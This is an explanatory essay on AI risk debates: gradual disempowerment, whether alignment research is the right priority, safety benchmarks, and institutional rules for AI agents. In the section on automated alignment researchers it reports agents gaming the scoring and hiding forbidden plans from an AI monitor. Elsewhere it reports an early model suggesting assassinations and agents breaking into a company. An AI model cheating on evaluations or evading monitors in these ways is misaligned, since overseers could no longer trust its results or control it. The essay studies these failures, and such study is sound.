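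In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes*, Critch (2021), one of the two writers behind the multiplicity thesis, focuses on competition. In his main story, companies buy software that automates management, and those that don't buy it fall behind. The automated companies trade with one another faster than people can follow and form a self-sufficient "production web". Their boards can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or only appeasing it, and courts can't find any harm because goods are cheap and plentiful. Much later, the companies use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

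Critch then varies the story. In one version, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, banks keep up by automating, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries relax their rules to attract business, their economies boom, and stricter countries have to follow or fall behind. Each version ends the same way. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, which continues when someone disturbs one participant and doesn't depend on which participant takes which step. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one stops to look at something, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, so it can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, wrote in a comment (as tkgilbert) that the structure of a market, including its monopolies,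 unions and regulators, explains such outcomes better than individual firms' choices do.

Developers can intervene in Critch's story by giving every system a strong preference against marginalising people. Someone can also reduce the competitive pressure and give companies more cooperative ways to deal with each other. Critch considers both interventions valuable and probably necessary.

Readers objected that the story works only because its systems are misaligned. Critch does write that the companies' true objectives are opaque "networks of parameters" tuned for productive business. An aligned chief-executive program, the readers argued, would tell its board where things were heading and would work as hard to secure food as to build factories. Critch answered that the board would already have told the program to consult it less often, because meetings were slow and rivals had dropped them.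 The program might warn that its decisions would then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board would tell it to go ahead. He also thinks of alignment as a matter of degree, and even a system that is 99.99 per cent faithful may not be safe if its errors compound, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero.

The multiplication holds only if errors build up and nobody corrects them, which is a strong assumption about a company whose owners still want it to serve them. The hurried board is more believable, because managers do give up oversight to save time, and a program could obey every instruction while its owners lost track of the business. The story's ending is harder to accept if the systems stay obedient. Critch has to explain why none of the owners, who by then are immensely rich and running out of air, can get their own companies to produce it.

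### If the owners stay in control

Even if AI systems always obey their owners, the rest of society might lose control of those owners. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho argues that people worry too much about controlling AI and too little about "who controls those who control the AI". He calls his scenario a tail risk, an unlikely outcome bad enough to prepare for.

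The scenario begins when governments, desperate for growth and afraid of falling behind other countries, exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. The companies use that advantage to buy firms in energy, logistics and other industries. They also become partners of the security services, because AI has military uses. Carvalho expects that a few companies, mainly in the United States and China, could end up controlling much of the world's cognitive labour. They could punish a country by cutting off its access to AI, which would work like a national strike called by a company.

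In the second part of the scenario, the rich stop needing everyone else. Carvalho argues that advanced economies introduced unemployment insurance, pensions and public schools to prevent the socialist revolutions that industrialisation threatened to cause. Once robots can work and fight, the rich benefit less from educating the public and have less reason to fear its anger. They would have no incentive to support a universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, and they might dismantle some existing programmes.

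Carvalho's third mechanism is a decline in human skill. People who expect to lose to a machine may stop investing in difficult skills, and they would have fewer successful people to learn from. Human ability, which is usually treated as a fixed standard for measuring AI, would then fall while AI improved. He therefore thinks the expected surge in growth might never come and that output could even shrink.

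The first mechanism depends on how hard it is for competitors to catch up with the leading AI companies. If advanced models become cheap to build, no small group can ration access to them. The other two mechanisms don't require a monopoly, as Carvalho notes. But the second depends on machines that can replace nearly everyone, including soldiers, and it assumes that the people at the top share a common interest. Historically, they have often fought one another and looked for popular support when they did.

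### What has happened to jobs so far

All these accounts begin with AI replacing human work, and employment records can test that first step. The best-known study is by the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. The title of their August 2026 update begins *No Widespread Displacement*, but they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The first version, a year earlier, had reported a relative decline of 13 per cent.

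The figure is a relative gap, which also widens when employment grows elsewhere, so it doesn't mean that 19 per cent of these young people lost their jobs. Other possible causes include the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and technology companies' heavy hiring during the pandemic. Firms that need to save money often stop recruiting beginners first. The original study allowed for shocks to individual firms, which accounts for anything that affected all of a firm's staff equally. It is harder to rule out causes that affected junior staff in certain occupations, such as moving entry-level programming abroad. Some firms may also have cut junior posts because they expect AI to do the work later. AI would then be the cause, but the cuts wouldn't show that it can already do the job.

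One would nevertheless expect entry-level hiring to fall early on. A firm can shrink without dismissing anyone by not replacing people who leave, and total employment would barely change at first. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents. An experienced employee with a good assistant may do work that a firm would once have given to two beginners. If this continues, it also bears on Carvalho's worry about skills, because the experienced staff of the 2040s will come from today's beginners.

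None of this shows that workers are losing political influence. A state could lose some wage-tax revenue and remain accountable to its voters. The later steps of the argument still rest on history and analogy.

### Institutions that could interrupt the process

Income insurance protects people's income when they lose their jobs. Unemployment benefits already do this, but typically for a limited time, because they are designed for people who will find other work. If whole occupations shrink, people would need longer support, such as wage insurance that tops up the pay of those who move to worse jobs, or a UBI. The welfare states of the last century show that governments can build such schemes on a large scale. Cash trials can show how recipients spend the money and whether they work less. They can't show whether a state would keep paying people whose work it no longer needs, because in a trial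 an outside funder has already agreed to pay.

These payments need funding, and many governments rely heavily on taxes on wages. Taxing profits, capital or the use of AI would still raise revenue as wages shrank. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that people could easily tax the income of AI systems at more than 50 per cent. Recent experience with taxing large companies is less encouraging. In 2021 governments agreed through the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, on a minimum corporate tax of 15 per cent. According to an opinion piece in IPS Journal, Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal as soon as he returned to office. One country can still tax profits made within its borders, but companies might leave, as in Critch's version with the competing governments.

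Such taxes protect public services, but they also make the government depend on AI profits rather than on its citizens' work, which is the dependence Kulveit and colleagues fear. Tax reform would therefore have to come with strong protection for elections, courts and the right to protest.

Broader ownership of capital addresses this more directly, since people would receive part of the profits as owners instead of relying on the state's generosity. A government could give every citizen shares that they can't sell, or hold shares for them in a public fund. Alaska invests part of its oil revenue in a similar fund and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982, so a state can share income that doesn't come from its citizens' labour. But in 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the dividend to help cover a budget shortfall. Payments from a public fund therefore depend on political decisions,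 although the Alaskans who lost money could still vote.

Carvalho's main remedy is competition policy, which intervenes at the point where market power becomes political power. Regulators could block AI companies from buying firms in other industries, or require them to serve all customers on equal terms so they couldn't cut off a rival or a country. Competition authorities have broken up and restrained large companies before, so the legal tools exist. But governments may want a national champion, and in Carvalho's story they grant the exemptions.

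More competition would also worsen the problem Critch describes. The companies in his account drop their safeguards because rivals have dropped theirs, and competition law often forbids competitors to agree on limits. A sensible policy would break up concentrated power but still let companies agree on safety measures under public supervision. It would be hard to write, because companies can describe a price-fixing deal as a safety measure.

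Liability applies earliest, when a firm decides whether to automate. It is the rule that made each bank pay for its own claims, and a similar rule worked well on Garra's simulated pricing agents. But a lawsuit requires a victim, a measurable loss and a defendant. Liability is therefore useful against the ordinary externalities of AI, such as fraud that takes a family's savings, because the family can show all three. It is nearly useless against the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. If a citizen's vote matters a little less because the state no longer needs taxpayers, the citizen can't meet these requirements, and no particular company is to blame.

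The timing of government action also matters. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues for leaving much of this work until later, because a gradual problem becomes easier to understand as it unfolds and better AI will help people solve it. That argument is reasonable for technical questions such as how to tax AI services, but much weaker for decisions about who gets the money. On Carvalho's account, workers won the welfare state when employers and governments needed or feared them, and they would have less bargaining power after AI had replaced them. A legislature could pass a law now that pays people a dividend once wages fall below a set share of national income. A later legislature could repeal the law, but would have to take away a dividend that people were expecting.

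### Would honest advisers be enough?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that AI systems that really serve their users should be able to warn them when they are on course to lose power. It considers the few dozen people who run the most powerful governments and AI companies. If researchers have solved alignment, these leaders have truthful assistants far more capable than any human adviser. The assistants would tell them that they would lose power if they stayed on their present course, and the leaders would want to change it. There are few enough of them to negotiate a deal, and AI could help them check that everyone keeps to it. They also deal with each other repeatedly, so anyone who cheats risks losing the others' cooperation later.

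They might not even need a deal. Shareholders who care only about their own power will vote against any arrangement that takes it away, and they can change a company's direction as long as its systems are honest with them. Ordinary citizens could have AI representatives that read every bill and watch every official. The post also questions whether handing decisions to AI is a loss at all, since human decision-makers can be selfish and incompetent. The post, described as very rough notes, guesses that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

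Much of this is persuasive, and it explains why the extinction of the owners is the least convincing part of Critch's story. But knowing about a danger doesn't always let people escape it. Every bank in the example could have a perfect adviser and still switch, because the banks lack a binding agreement. Scientific panels have clearly warned governments about climate change for decades, yet governments have done less than they agree is needed.

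The underlying disagreement is about whether people who stay in charge of their AI systems can compete with people who don't. Suppose one group tells its systems to become as powerful as possible, and another gives the same instruction but insists on staying in charge. Some people expect the first group to win but lose control of everything. Others reply that aligned systems could compete just as hard for the second group and let it decide afterwards how to use what they gain, so staying in charge would put it at almost no disadvantage.

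The answer depends on whether human control sets the second group back once or slows its growth every year. If the group loses 10 per cent of its resources once, while it makes its systems trustworthy, it stays 10 per cent behind. If supervision slows its growth by 1 per cent every year, it falls to half the size of its rival in about 70 years, and sooner if the whole economy speeds up. Nobody has a good estimate of the size of this setback. It probably depends on how much people still need to check systems they believe are aligned, so progress in alignment would reduce it.

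The reply also assumes that people have advisers that work for them, which is much more likely to be true of a head of government than of a laid-off clerk. Governments may keep the most capable models for themselves, especially if they think a citizen could use one to organise a revolt. A company that rents out an adviser decides how to train it, so it could be aligned in the narrow sense and still serve a developer that wants its customers to spend more or oppose a tax on AI.

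People may not choose truthful advisers even when they can. In the most pessimistic scenario that *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* considers, about twenty leading companies compete for users with systems that flatter them and play down what they are losing. Some companies still sell truthful systems, but most people take their warnings as an attack on their status. *Who's in Charge?* says that relying on an AI system can be harmless, but becomes harmful when it gives people a distorted picture of reality or leads them to judgements that aren't really their own, both of which are hard for the people affected to notice. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) also treats advice as a way people can lose control, whereas an older tradition considered a system safe if it only answered questions.

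The law addresses a similar problem with lawyers and trustees by making them liable if they serve someone else at their client's expense. Legislators could make companies that run AI advisers liable in the same way. To enforce this, someone would have to detect when an adviser was slanting its answers, even if the adviser knew more than the person checking it.

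## The case that alignment research is the wrong priority

Alignment researchers work on the technical problem of detecting whether an AI adviser is slanting its answers. Obedient systems can do harm, but that doesn't make alignment research a mistake. Some critics think it is a mistake, or close to one, because it draws effort away from more useful work and part of it makes AI more dangerous.

### Casper's argument

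In March 2025, Casper argued at length that alignment research is the wrong priority. People in AI safety constantly ask one another "What are your timelines?", as if humanity would either succeed or fail at one critical moment. Casper instead expects a long series of problems, and he thinks safety will be an "ongoing, unsexy struggle".

Casper argues that if AI transforms the world and humanity survives, either one coalition will control the technology everywhere or many people will have it. He thinks global control is unlikely because existing power structures are hard to overthrow. Nuclear weapons could have given one country such control in the 1940s, but none achieved it. He expects AI to spread as other transformative technologies have, which would make it almost inevitable that some of the people developing it are malicious or reckless.

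In *The second system problem*, the blogger dynomight imagines a careful developer who builds an AI that will never hurt anyone. A sloppy neighbour admires it, builds another without solving the safety problem, and everyone dies. The careful developer could have built a guardian AI to stop the neighbour, but many of the restrictions that make an AI safe would also make it a poor guardian. An AI that can only answer questions, for instance, would lose to one that can act.

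Casper then argues that alignment would be enough only if catastrophes came solely from particular people's choices, rather than from wider processes such as gradual disempowerment, and if the people in control of AI were reliably benevolent and responsible. He doubts both conditions. Judging by past wars and engineering disasters, he also thinks there is very little chance that a catastrophe would be triggered by people who were following the best safety practices of their time.

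Casper's main example is nuclear technology. Engineers have virtually solved its alignment problem, since reactors produce energy when their operators want it and bombs destroy cities when governments want that. The danger of nuclear war persists for institutional reasons. Casper therefore wants the field to focus on building government capacity, making developers more transparent and accountable, and preparing for disasters.

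These premises make a good case that alignment isn't sufficient. To show that alignment research is the wrong priority, Casper also has to show that more of it would be worth little, and the spread of AI could make it worth more. If many careless people can build powerful systems, a lot depends on which safety methods are standard and easy to adopt. The sloppy neighbour might well use a method that came with the software and didn't reduce performance, but a regulator would have to enforce one that was hard to adopt or made the system perform worse.

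The premise about best practice assumes that the practice is good enough. With a new technology, careful people can follow the best available practice and still cause a disaster. The Comet, the first jet airliner, met the safety standards of its day, but two Comets broke up in flight in 1954 because of metal fatigue, which engineers did not yet understand well enough.

In his reply to Casper, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes agrees that careful developers would probably not be the ones to cause a catastrophe. But he thinks human extinction is likely unless people either never build superintelligent AI, or both work out adequate safety practices and make sure developers follow them. He compares the problem to virus laboratories, and says the Wuhan Institute of Virology studies potential pandemic viruses at biosafety level 2, although level 4, the strictest, exists. He wants some people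 to make level 4 equipment cheap and easy to use, others to press laboratories to adopt it, and others to argue against doing the research at all.

Casper answered that he is glad such protocols exist, just as he is glad that nuclear weapons don't explode by accident. He objected that the leading companies and their allies put more into alignment than its usefulness justifies. This claim is more modest than the one the essay's tone suggests, and the nuclear example fits it better. In 1961 an American bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over North Carolina, and a government engineer later concluded that a single switch had prevented one from exploding. Nuclear weapons are as safe from accidental explosion as they are partly because engineers kept working on the problem.

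The example also leaves out the danger that worries alignment researchers most, an AGI with goals of its own. One commenter objected that Casper never mentions this danger, which the field was founded to address. A treaty between two governments can restrain their bombs because a bomb does nothing until somebody launches it, but an AGI with its own goals could act without anyone's order.

### Whether present methods are good enough

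Much of the case depends on Casper's view that developers are, more likely than not, already good enough at alignment. If he is right, further alignment research adds little, whatever happens to institutions. Byrnes called this position coherent but said it needed its own essay, which would argue that alignment is easy and that research on deception and oversight wastes time. A separate essay would argue that governance is going badly, and Byrnes would agree only with that one.

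He expects future AI to differ from present systems in ways that make it much harder to align. Without better methods, he argues, people will eventually know how to build ever more powerful minds that don't care whether humans live or die. More and more people will learn how, and using these minds will be very profitable. He compares this to slave labour, which is profitable until the slaves revolt.

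Neither Casper nor Byrnes offered direct evidence about how hard future systems will be to align. Casper referred Byrnes back to his own point about best practice, but that point concerns who is likely to cause a disaster and doesn't show that present methods would work if everyone used them. Casper also wrote before the 2026 incidents in which developers' own agents broke rules. Whether alignment is good enough also depends on what people use AI for. An error rate that is tolerable in a chatbot could be disastrous in an agent that takes thousands of actions a day with nobody watching.

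### Faster progress and easier misuse

Casper also thinks alignment research can do harm, by speeding up AI development and by making misuse more damaging. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) takes both worries seriously, although it strongly supports alignment research. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback made GPT-4 more useful, which may have made customers willing to pay more for it and so given OpenAI more money to train the next model. Research on the inner workings of models can also produce ideas for building better ones. Guest and colleagues doubt that such accidental discoveries matter much, since many people are trying to make AI more capable on purpose. The size of the speed-up is hard to establish, because nobody can observe how AI would have developed without alignment research.

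The worry about misuse depends on whose wishes the system serves. OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible and only later trained it to avoid harm. When a tester of the early version posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI progress, the model suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them. The first stage of training had made the model serve its users better, which made it more dangerous when those users meant harm. The second stage protects against malicious users, but not against a malicious developer, who can leave it out.

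*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current alignment techniques and their foreseeable improvements plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. It doesn't conclude that alignment research should stop, because it holds that misaligned AGI would also pose catastrophic risks and that a system can in principle be aligned without making misuse more likely. To reduce the risk of misuse, it recommends making systems robust, developing methods to control them and, above all, governing them well.

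Partial success can also be dangerous. Guest and colleagues describe a "valley" in which a system is safe enough for its developer to release but too risky for society. Suppose, using invented figures, that releasing a system would earn its developer $10 billion and bring everyone else another $10 billion in benefits. An accident would cost $200 billion, and the developer would pay $20 billion of that. The developer can expect to gain from release if the chance of an accident is below 50 per cent, but society as a whole can expect to gain only if it is below 10 per cent.

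| Chance of an accident | Does the developer release it? | Expected result for society |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | $0 |
| 30% | Yes | $40bn loss |
| 5% | Yes | $10bn gain |

In this example, alignment research that halves the risk from 60 to 30 per cent makes society worse off. A licensing body that refused any system with a risk above 10 per cent would prevent the loss and give the developer a reason to pay for the research that gets the risk down to 5 per cent. This is a strong argument for having rules in place while the research goes on, but not much of an argument against the research, because without it the system never becomes safe enough to be worth releasing.

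### Safety outside the model

The usual technical answer to misuse is to train models to refuse harmful requests. In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in their newsletter Normal Tech in 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor describe the limits of this approach. They point out that a phishing email is an ordinary email, which might say that a deadline is close and ask the reader to open a link. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model never sees, so a model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Similarly, most of the questions a bioterrorist would ask are about ordinary biology.

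Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong where the attack arrives. Email scanners and lists of malicious websites stop phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. Companies that host models can also review the hundreds of requests one account has made, which is more informative than judging each request as it comes in. Narayanan and Kapoor also want outsiders to lead the search for dangerous uses. Developers have a reason not to search thoroughly, because a developer that found its model could help hackers, and had no way to prevent it, would have to admit that it was knowingly releasing such a model.

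Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, objects to the blanket statement in Narayanan and Kapoor's title. He argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system around it or in the way people deploy it, and that choosing between them takes skill. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves allow exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which models should refuse to produce because they are harmful however they are used.

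Their argument is mainly about misuse, and they say it applies less strongly to accidents and to systems that exploit flaws in their goals. Casper cites it for a claim about safety in general, which it can't fully support. A system that deceives its own developer isn't failing because it lacks context. The argument has also become somewhat weaker for misuse as people give AI agents longer tasks. An agent that writes the email, builds the fake login page and collects the passwords can see the whole attack and could refuse. A criminal could still get around this by giving each part to a separate agent.

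### What safety benchmarks measure

Casper also doubts whether research labeled "safety" improves safety at all. He cites *Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren, Basart and colleagues, who examined the benchmarks researchers use to measure progress.

Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They combined these into a single capability score with principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combination of test results on which the models differ most. They then compared how the models ranked on capability with how they ranked on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100 per cent means that the two rankings are identical, and minus 100 per cent means that one is the reverse of the other. These are some of the results:

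| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, used in research on supervising AI | Understanding long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite tricks | −31.4% |
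| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ordinary capability tests correlate with one another at 67.5 per cent on average, so the first four benchmarks are hard to distinguish from them. Ren and colleagues found this overlap in around half of the safety benchmarks they studied. A company can raise its score on these benchmarks just by training a larger model, and then present the result as progress on safety.

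This is a serious criticism of those benchmarks, and of any company that advertises its scores on them. It doesn't count against alignment research as a whole, because the last three rows of the table describe problems that don't go away as models get larger. The more capable models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, and they knew much more that would help someone build a weapon. Ren and colleagues recommend working on this kind of problem. They call alignment theory counterproductive as a guide to research and want better measurement in its place.

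A correlation across models also doesn't show whether a particular technique works. One common score for calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, has a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy across language models. The score is therefore a poor way to compare calibration between models, but it can still show whether a technique has improved one model. The study used models from 2024 or earlier, so its exact figures may not hold for current ones.

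### Who gains from the emphasis

Casper finds it suspicious that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind admit that AI could be catastrophic but describe the danger mostly as an alignment problem. The alignment goals these companies call necessary could bring them trillions of dollars and enough power to rival democratic governments. An article in The Conversation argues that talk of alignment presents AI companies as guardians against rogue AI, when the companies themselves may be causing harm. It also objects to technologists deciding which risks and values count, though it accepts that alignment research can be useful. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it would be convenient for companies if safety were a property of models, because they could test a model, declare it safe, and be liable only if that guarantee failed.

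A claim can be convenient for a company and still be true. The companies' interest is a good reason for outsiders to check their claims, and for legislators not to let them define safety. It may also be a reason to put more public money into alignment. Guest and colleagues argue that companies have strong incentives to make their systems useful but weaker ones to prevent large-scale harm, since they keep much of the profit and bear only part of the damage. The paper suggests that governments and foundations support alignment work that companies are likely to neglect, such as detecting when a system behaves in an unfamiliar way.

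Byrnes also thought Casper had misdescribed the people in the field. Casper replied that he judged people by their actions, and that most researchers who study deception, supervision or the inner workings of models act as if a technical solution would be enough. Byrnes answered that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment organisations, had moved from technical research to governance. He also thought it would be circular to select people who do technical work and then treat that work as evidence of their beliefs. Another commenter does technical research because that is what they are best at, but gives almost all their donations to AI governance. People's jobs are poor evidence of what they think the world needs, although a field full of technical people may still choose too many technical projects.

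### If smarter systems could fix institutions

One of Casper's readers argued instead that if people manage to align or control very powerful AI, the problems institutions face today will mostly disappear, because being smarter solves most failures of coordination. In this reader's view, the critical period would then last a few decades at most and end when humanity handed control to some kind of successor. Alignment would matter most because the successor's values would shape everything that followed.

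Casper thought this depended on ordinary institutions losing control to a small regime, which he considered unlikely. He also warned that people can use such views to justify harmful actions. The reader replied that no small regime was necessary, because the internet and the spread of democracy had already forced governments to change how they work, and systems much smarter than people would force larger changes.

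Better AI could help governments draft agreements and catch anyone who breaks them. It helps less when people's interests conflict, as when banks save money while their customers bear the losses from fraud. Whoever controls the smartest systems would also decide which problems those systems work on, and today's institutions will strongly influence who that is. If the reader is right about the handover, the next few decades are a bad time to neglect either alignment or institutions.

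### An experiment with automated researchers

The case for alignment research also depends on whether it gets results. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this on ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks, power seeking and inventing facts. AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 did the research.

For each problem, four agents first surveyed the existing research. Five others then worked in parallel on a small open model. Each agent proposed a training method, described it in a short paper, and submitted its code to an AI monitor. If the monitor approved, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared what they had learned. They repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours.

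Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score it closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A model that improves from 40 to 70 per cent has closed half the gap to 100 per cent. Each problem had three to five benchmarks, and the agents had to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each one. This mean multiplies the shares together, so a method that achieved nothing on one benchmark scored zero overall. The scoring program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

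These rules address much of the criticism in *Safetywashing*. Each trained model was measured against its own earlier version, and the agents could not use a stronger model's answers as training data, so the gains could not come from switching to a larger model.

On all ten problems, the leading method improved the model's score on another benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, these methods reduced almost every problem.

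The headline results are less clear about how much they fixed. In comparison runs on sycophancy, the complete set-up closed only 23 to 29 per cent of the gap. That is real progress for two days' work, but most of the measured problem remains.

Chen and colleagues also gave 28 people with experience in AI safety research up to eight hours each to propose methods. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the problems, and on every one the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because they could learn from each attempt, while the people never saw how their ideas did. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150, some of which will have scored well by luck. The more practical finding may be that an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

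In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 had to align an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, saved partway through training. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions and reached an alignment score of 65 per cent with about 2,400 training examples. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. But the early version had already had some training relevant to alignment, and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the final score. Two of the three researchers are also affiliated with Anthropic, whose models did the research and checked it for cheating, so it would be useful for outsiders to repeat the work.

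Chen and colleagues found 39 cases of cheating by agents among 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Other agents built training data that imitated the benchmark, or tried to hide a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the 39 cases became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and a more determined system might tamper with the scoring.

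These results weaken the claim that alignment research achieves nothing, but they also weaken the case for hiring many more people to improve scores on established benchmarks, since agents can now do much of that work cheaply. The low price makes it easier for careless developers to use the methods but doesn't ensure that they will. The same process could presumably train a model towards any measurable behaviour, including behaviour that serves a malicious owner.

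The remaining work is harder to automate. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each test would take far longer than 30 minutes, and alignment could fall behind capability. Other failures are new or rare and have no benchmark. Research on supervising systems that know more than their supervisors is especially hard to automate, because the people checking it can't reliably tell right answers from wrong ones.

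## How rules, monitoring and penalties change what AI agents do

Supervisors who can't tell whether an AI system's answers are right can still penalise it for what they see it do. A marketplace could fine an agent for overcharging without knowing why it overcharged, much as a city fines drivers for speeding without asking about their motives. People who want institutions for AI agents hope to use this to shape an agent's surroundings, by deciding what it may do, who watches it and how violations are penalised. Researchers have begun testing such rules on working language models.

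### Proposals for governing many agents at once

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, call this approach "institutional alignment". They compare reinforcement learning from human feedback to a parent correcting a child, and argue that one-to-one correction can't scale to billions of agents. Societies can function without every citizen being virtuous. A courtroom works because judge, attorney and jury are defined roles that different people can fill, and Evans and colleagues want similar roles for AI agents. They also want AI systems to check one another. For example, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination. The comparison with courts slightly overstates what defined roles can achieve, because courts also depend on who fills them. A court with a bribed judge doesn't work, and societies take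 great care in choosing and removing judges.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) starts from the possibility that AGI first appears as a network of specialised agents, none of which is generally intelligent. Krier, a co-author, expects AGI to be many systems rather than one. In the paper's example, an agent asked for a financial report divides the work among other agents, which find the company's filings, extract the figures and analyse them. None of the agents could have produced the report alone, so a developer who tested each one separately would underestimate what they can do together.

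Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defence: the design of the market where agents deal with each other, basic safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. The market's operators would keep it apart from the open internet and real financial systems, and people would check its outputs before they took effect outside. If each layer missed a tenth of harmful actions and the layers failed independently, one harmful action in 10,000 would get past all four. If all the layers relied on the same faulty records, the share could be close to one in ten. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want layers that fail for different reasons, in addition to safeguards on each agent.

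Isolating an AI agent makes it less useful, since an agent that can't reach the outside world can't book a flight or pay a supplier. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) predicts that, unless something changes, a vast agent economy will emerge by accident and will probably be open to the human economy.

Pierucci and colleagues develop a more specific scheme in *Institutional AI*. They argue that training alone leaves three problems: models can acquire goals their developers didn't intend, they may treat safety instructions as non-binding when the instructions get in the way, and agents that behave well alone may collude when they interact. Their remedy is a governance graph, a public map of the standings an agent can have (such as active, warned, fined or suspended), the evidence that changes an agent's standing, and the ways back to good standing. Designing such a graph is a problem in mechanism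 design, the part of economics that studies which rules lead self-interested participants to a desired collective result. Pierucci and colleagues still consider prompts and safety training crucial. They have good reason to, because a fine may not deter an agent that has acquired a goal other than money.

Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, takes seven principles from research on human institutions and applies them to a scientific journal whose authors and reviewers are AI agents:

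| Principle | What it could mean for the journal |
|---|---|
| Reciprocal contribution | Operators earn the right to submit papers by reviewing others |
| Accountable authority | Agents become editors by performing well, and authors can appeal |
| Separate functions | Reviewers judge whether a result is sound, apart from how important it is |
| Independent judgement | Reviewers from different operators record their views before they see anyone else's |
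| Criticism and correction | Replications earn rewards, and the journal revises the status of old claims |
| Human direction | People set the research goals and agents choose the methods |
| Adaptation | People compare alternative rules in experiments and revise them |

Törnberg runs a journal of this kind, MoltJournal, so he has a stake in the idea. But he warns against assuming that principles from human institutions will work for AI agents. If agents earn credits for reviews, for example, they may write superficial ones or trade favours. Agents also develop their own conventions, as OpenAI's did before they broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Törnberg wants researchers to put matched groups of agents under different rules and compare the results.

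### When breaking a rule stops paying

An agent that cares only about profit will obey a rule if breaking it costs more than it brings in. It may escape detection, so the penalty has to count in proportion to the chance of getting caught. Breaking the rule stops paying when

chance of detection × penalty > gain from breaking the rule.

A market with two firms shows what this requires. Suppose both firms sell the same product, each unit costs 10 to make, and the price is 100 minus the total number of units they produce. In the pricing experiments, firms chose prices. Here they choose quantities, which economists call Cournot competition. If a firm makes q units and its rival makes r, the firm's profit is

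(100 − q − r − 10) × q = (90 − q − r) × q.

For any r, this is highest when q = (90 − r) ÷ 2. When both firms choose their output this way, each produces 30 units, because (90 − 30) ÷ 2 = 30. If they instead act like a monopolist, they produce 45 units between them.

| | Output of each firm | Price | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| They compete | 30 | 40 | 900 |
| They collude | 22.5 | 55 | 1,012.5 |

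Colluding earns each firm an extra 112.5 a round, so the expected penalty per round must exceed that to deter it. If a regulator detects collusion in 25 per cent of rounds, the penalty must be more than 450, because 0.25 × 450 = 112.5. At 10 per cent detection, it must be more than 1,125, which is more than the firm's entire profit for the round. Better monitoring can therefore replace very large fines, which some firms couldn't pay.

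The form of the penalty also matters. Garra took the damages rule in his pricing experiment from a model by the economist Joseph Harrington, in which fixed fines have no effect on the price an established cartel eventually charges. A cartel that faces the same fine for any overcharge may as well charge the full amount, whereas damages grow with the overcharge. In the example, a firm's customers overpay by 15 on each of 22.5 units, or 337.5 in total. With a 25 per cent chance of detection, a firm that only had to repay this sum would expect to lose about 84, and collusion would still be profitable. Triple damages, which American law allows the victims of a cartel to claim, would raise the expected loss to about 253.

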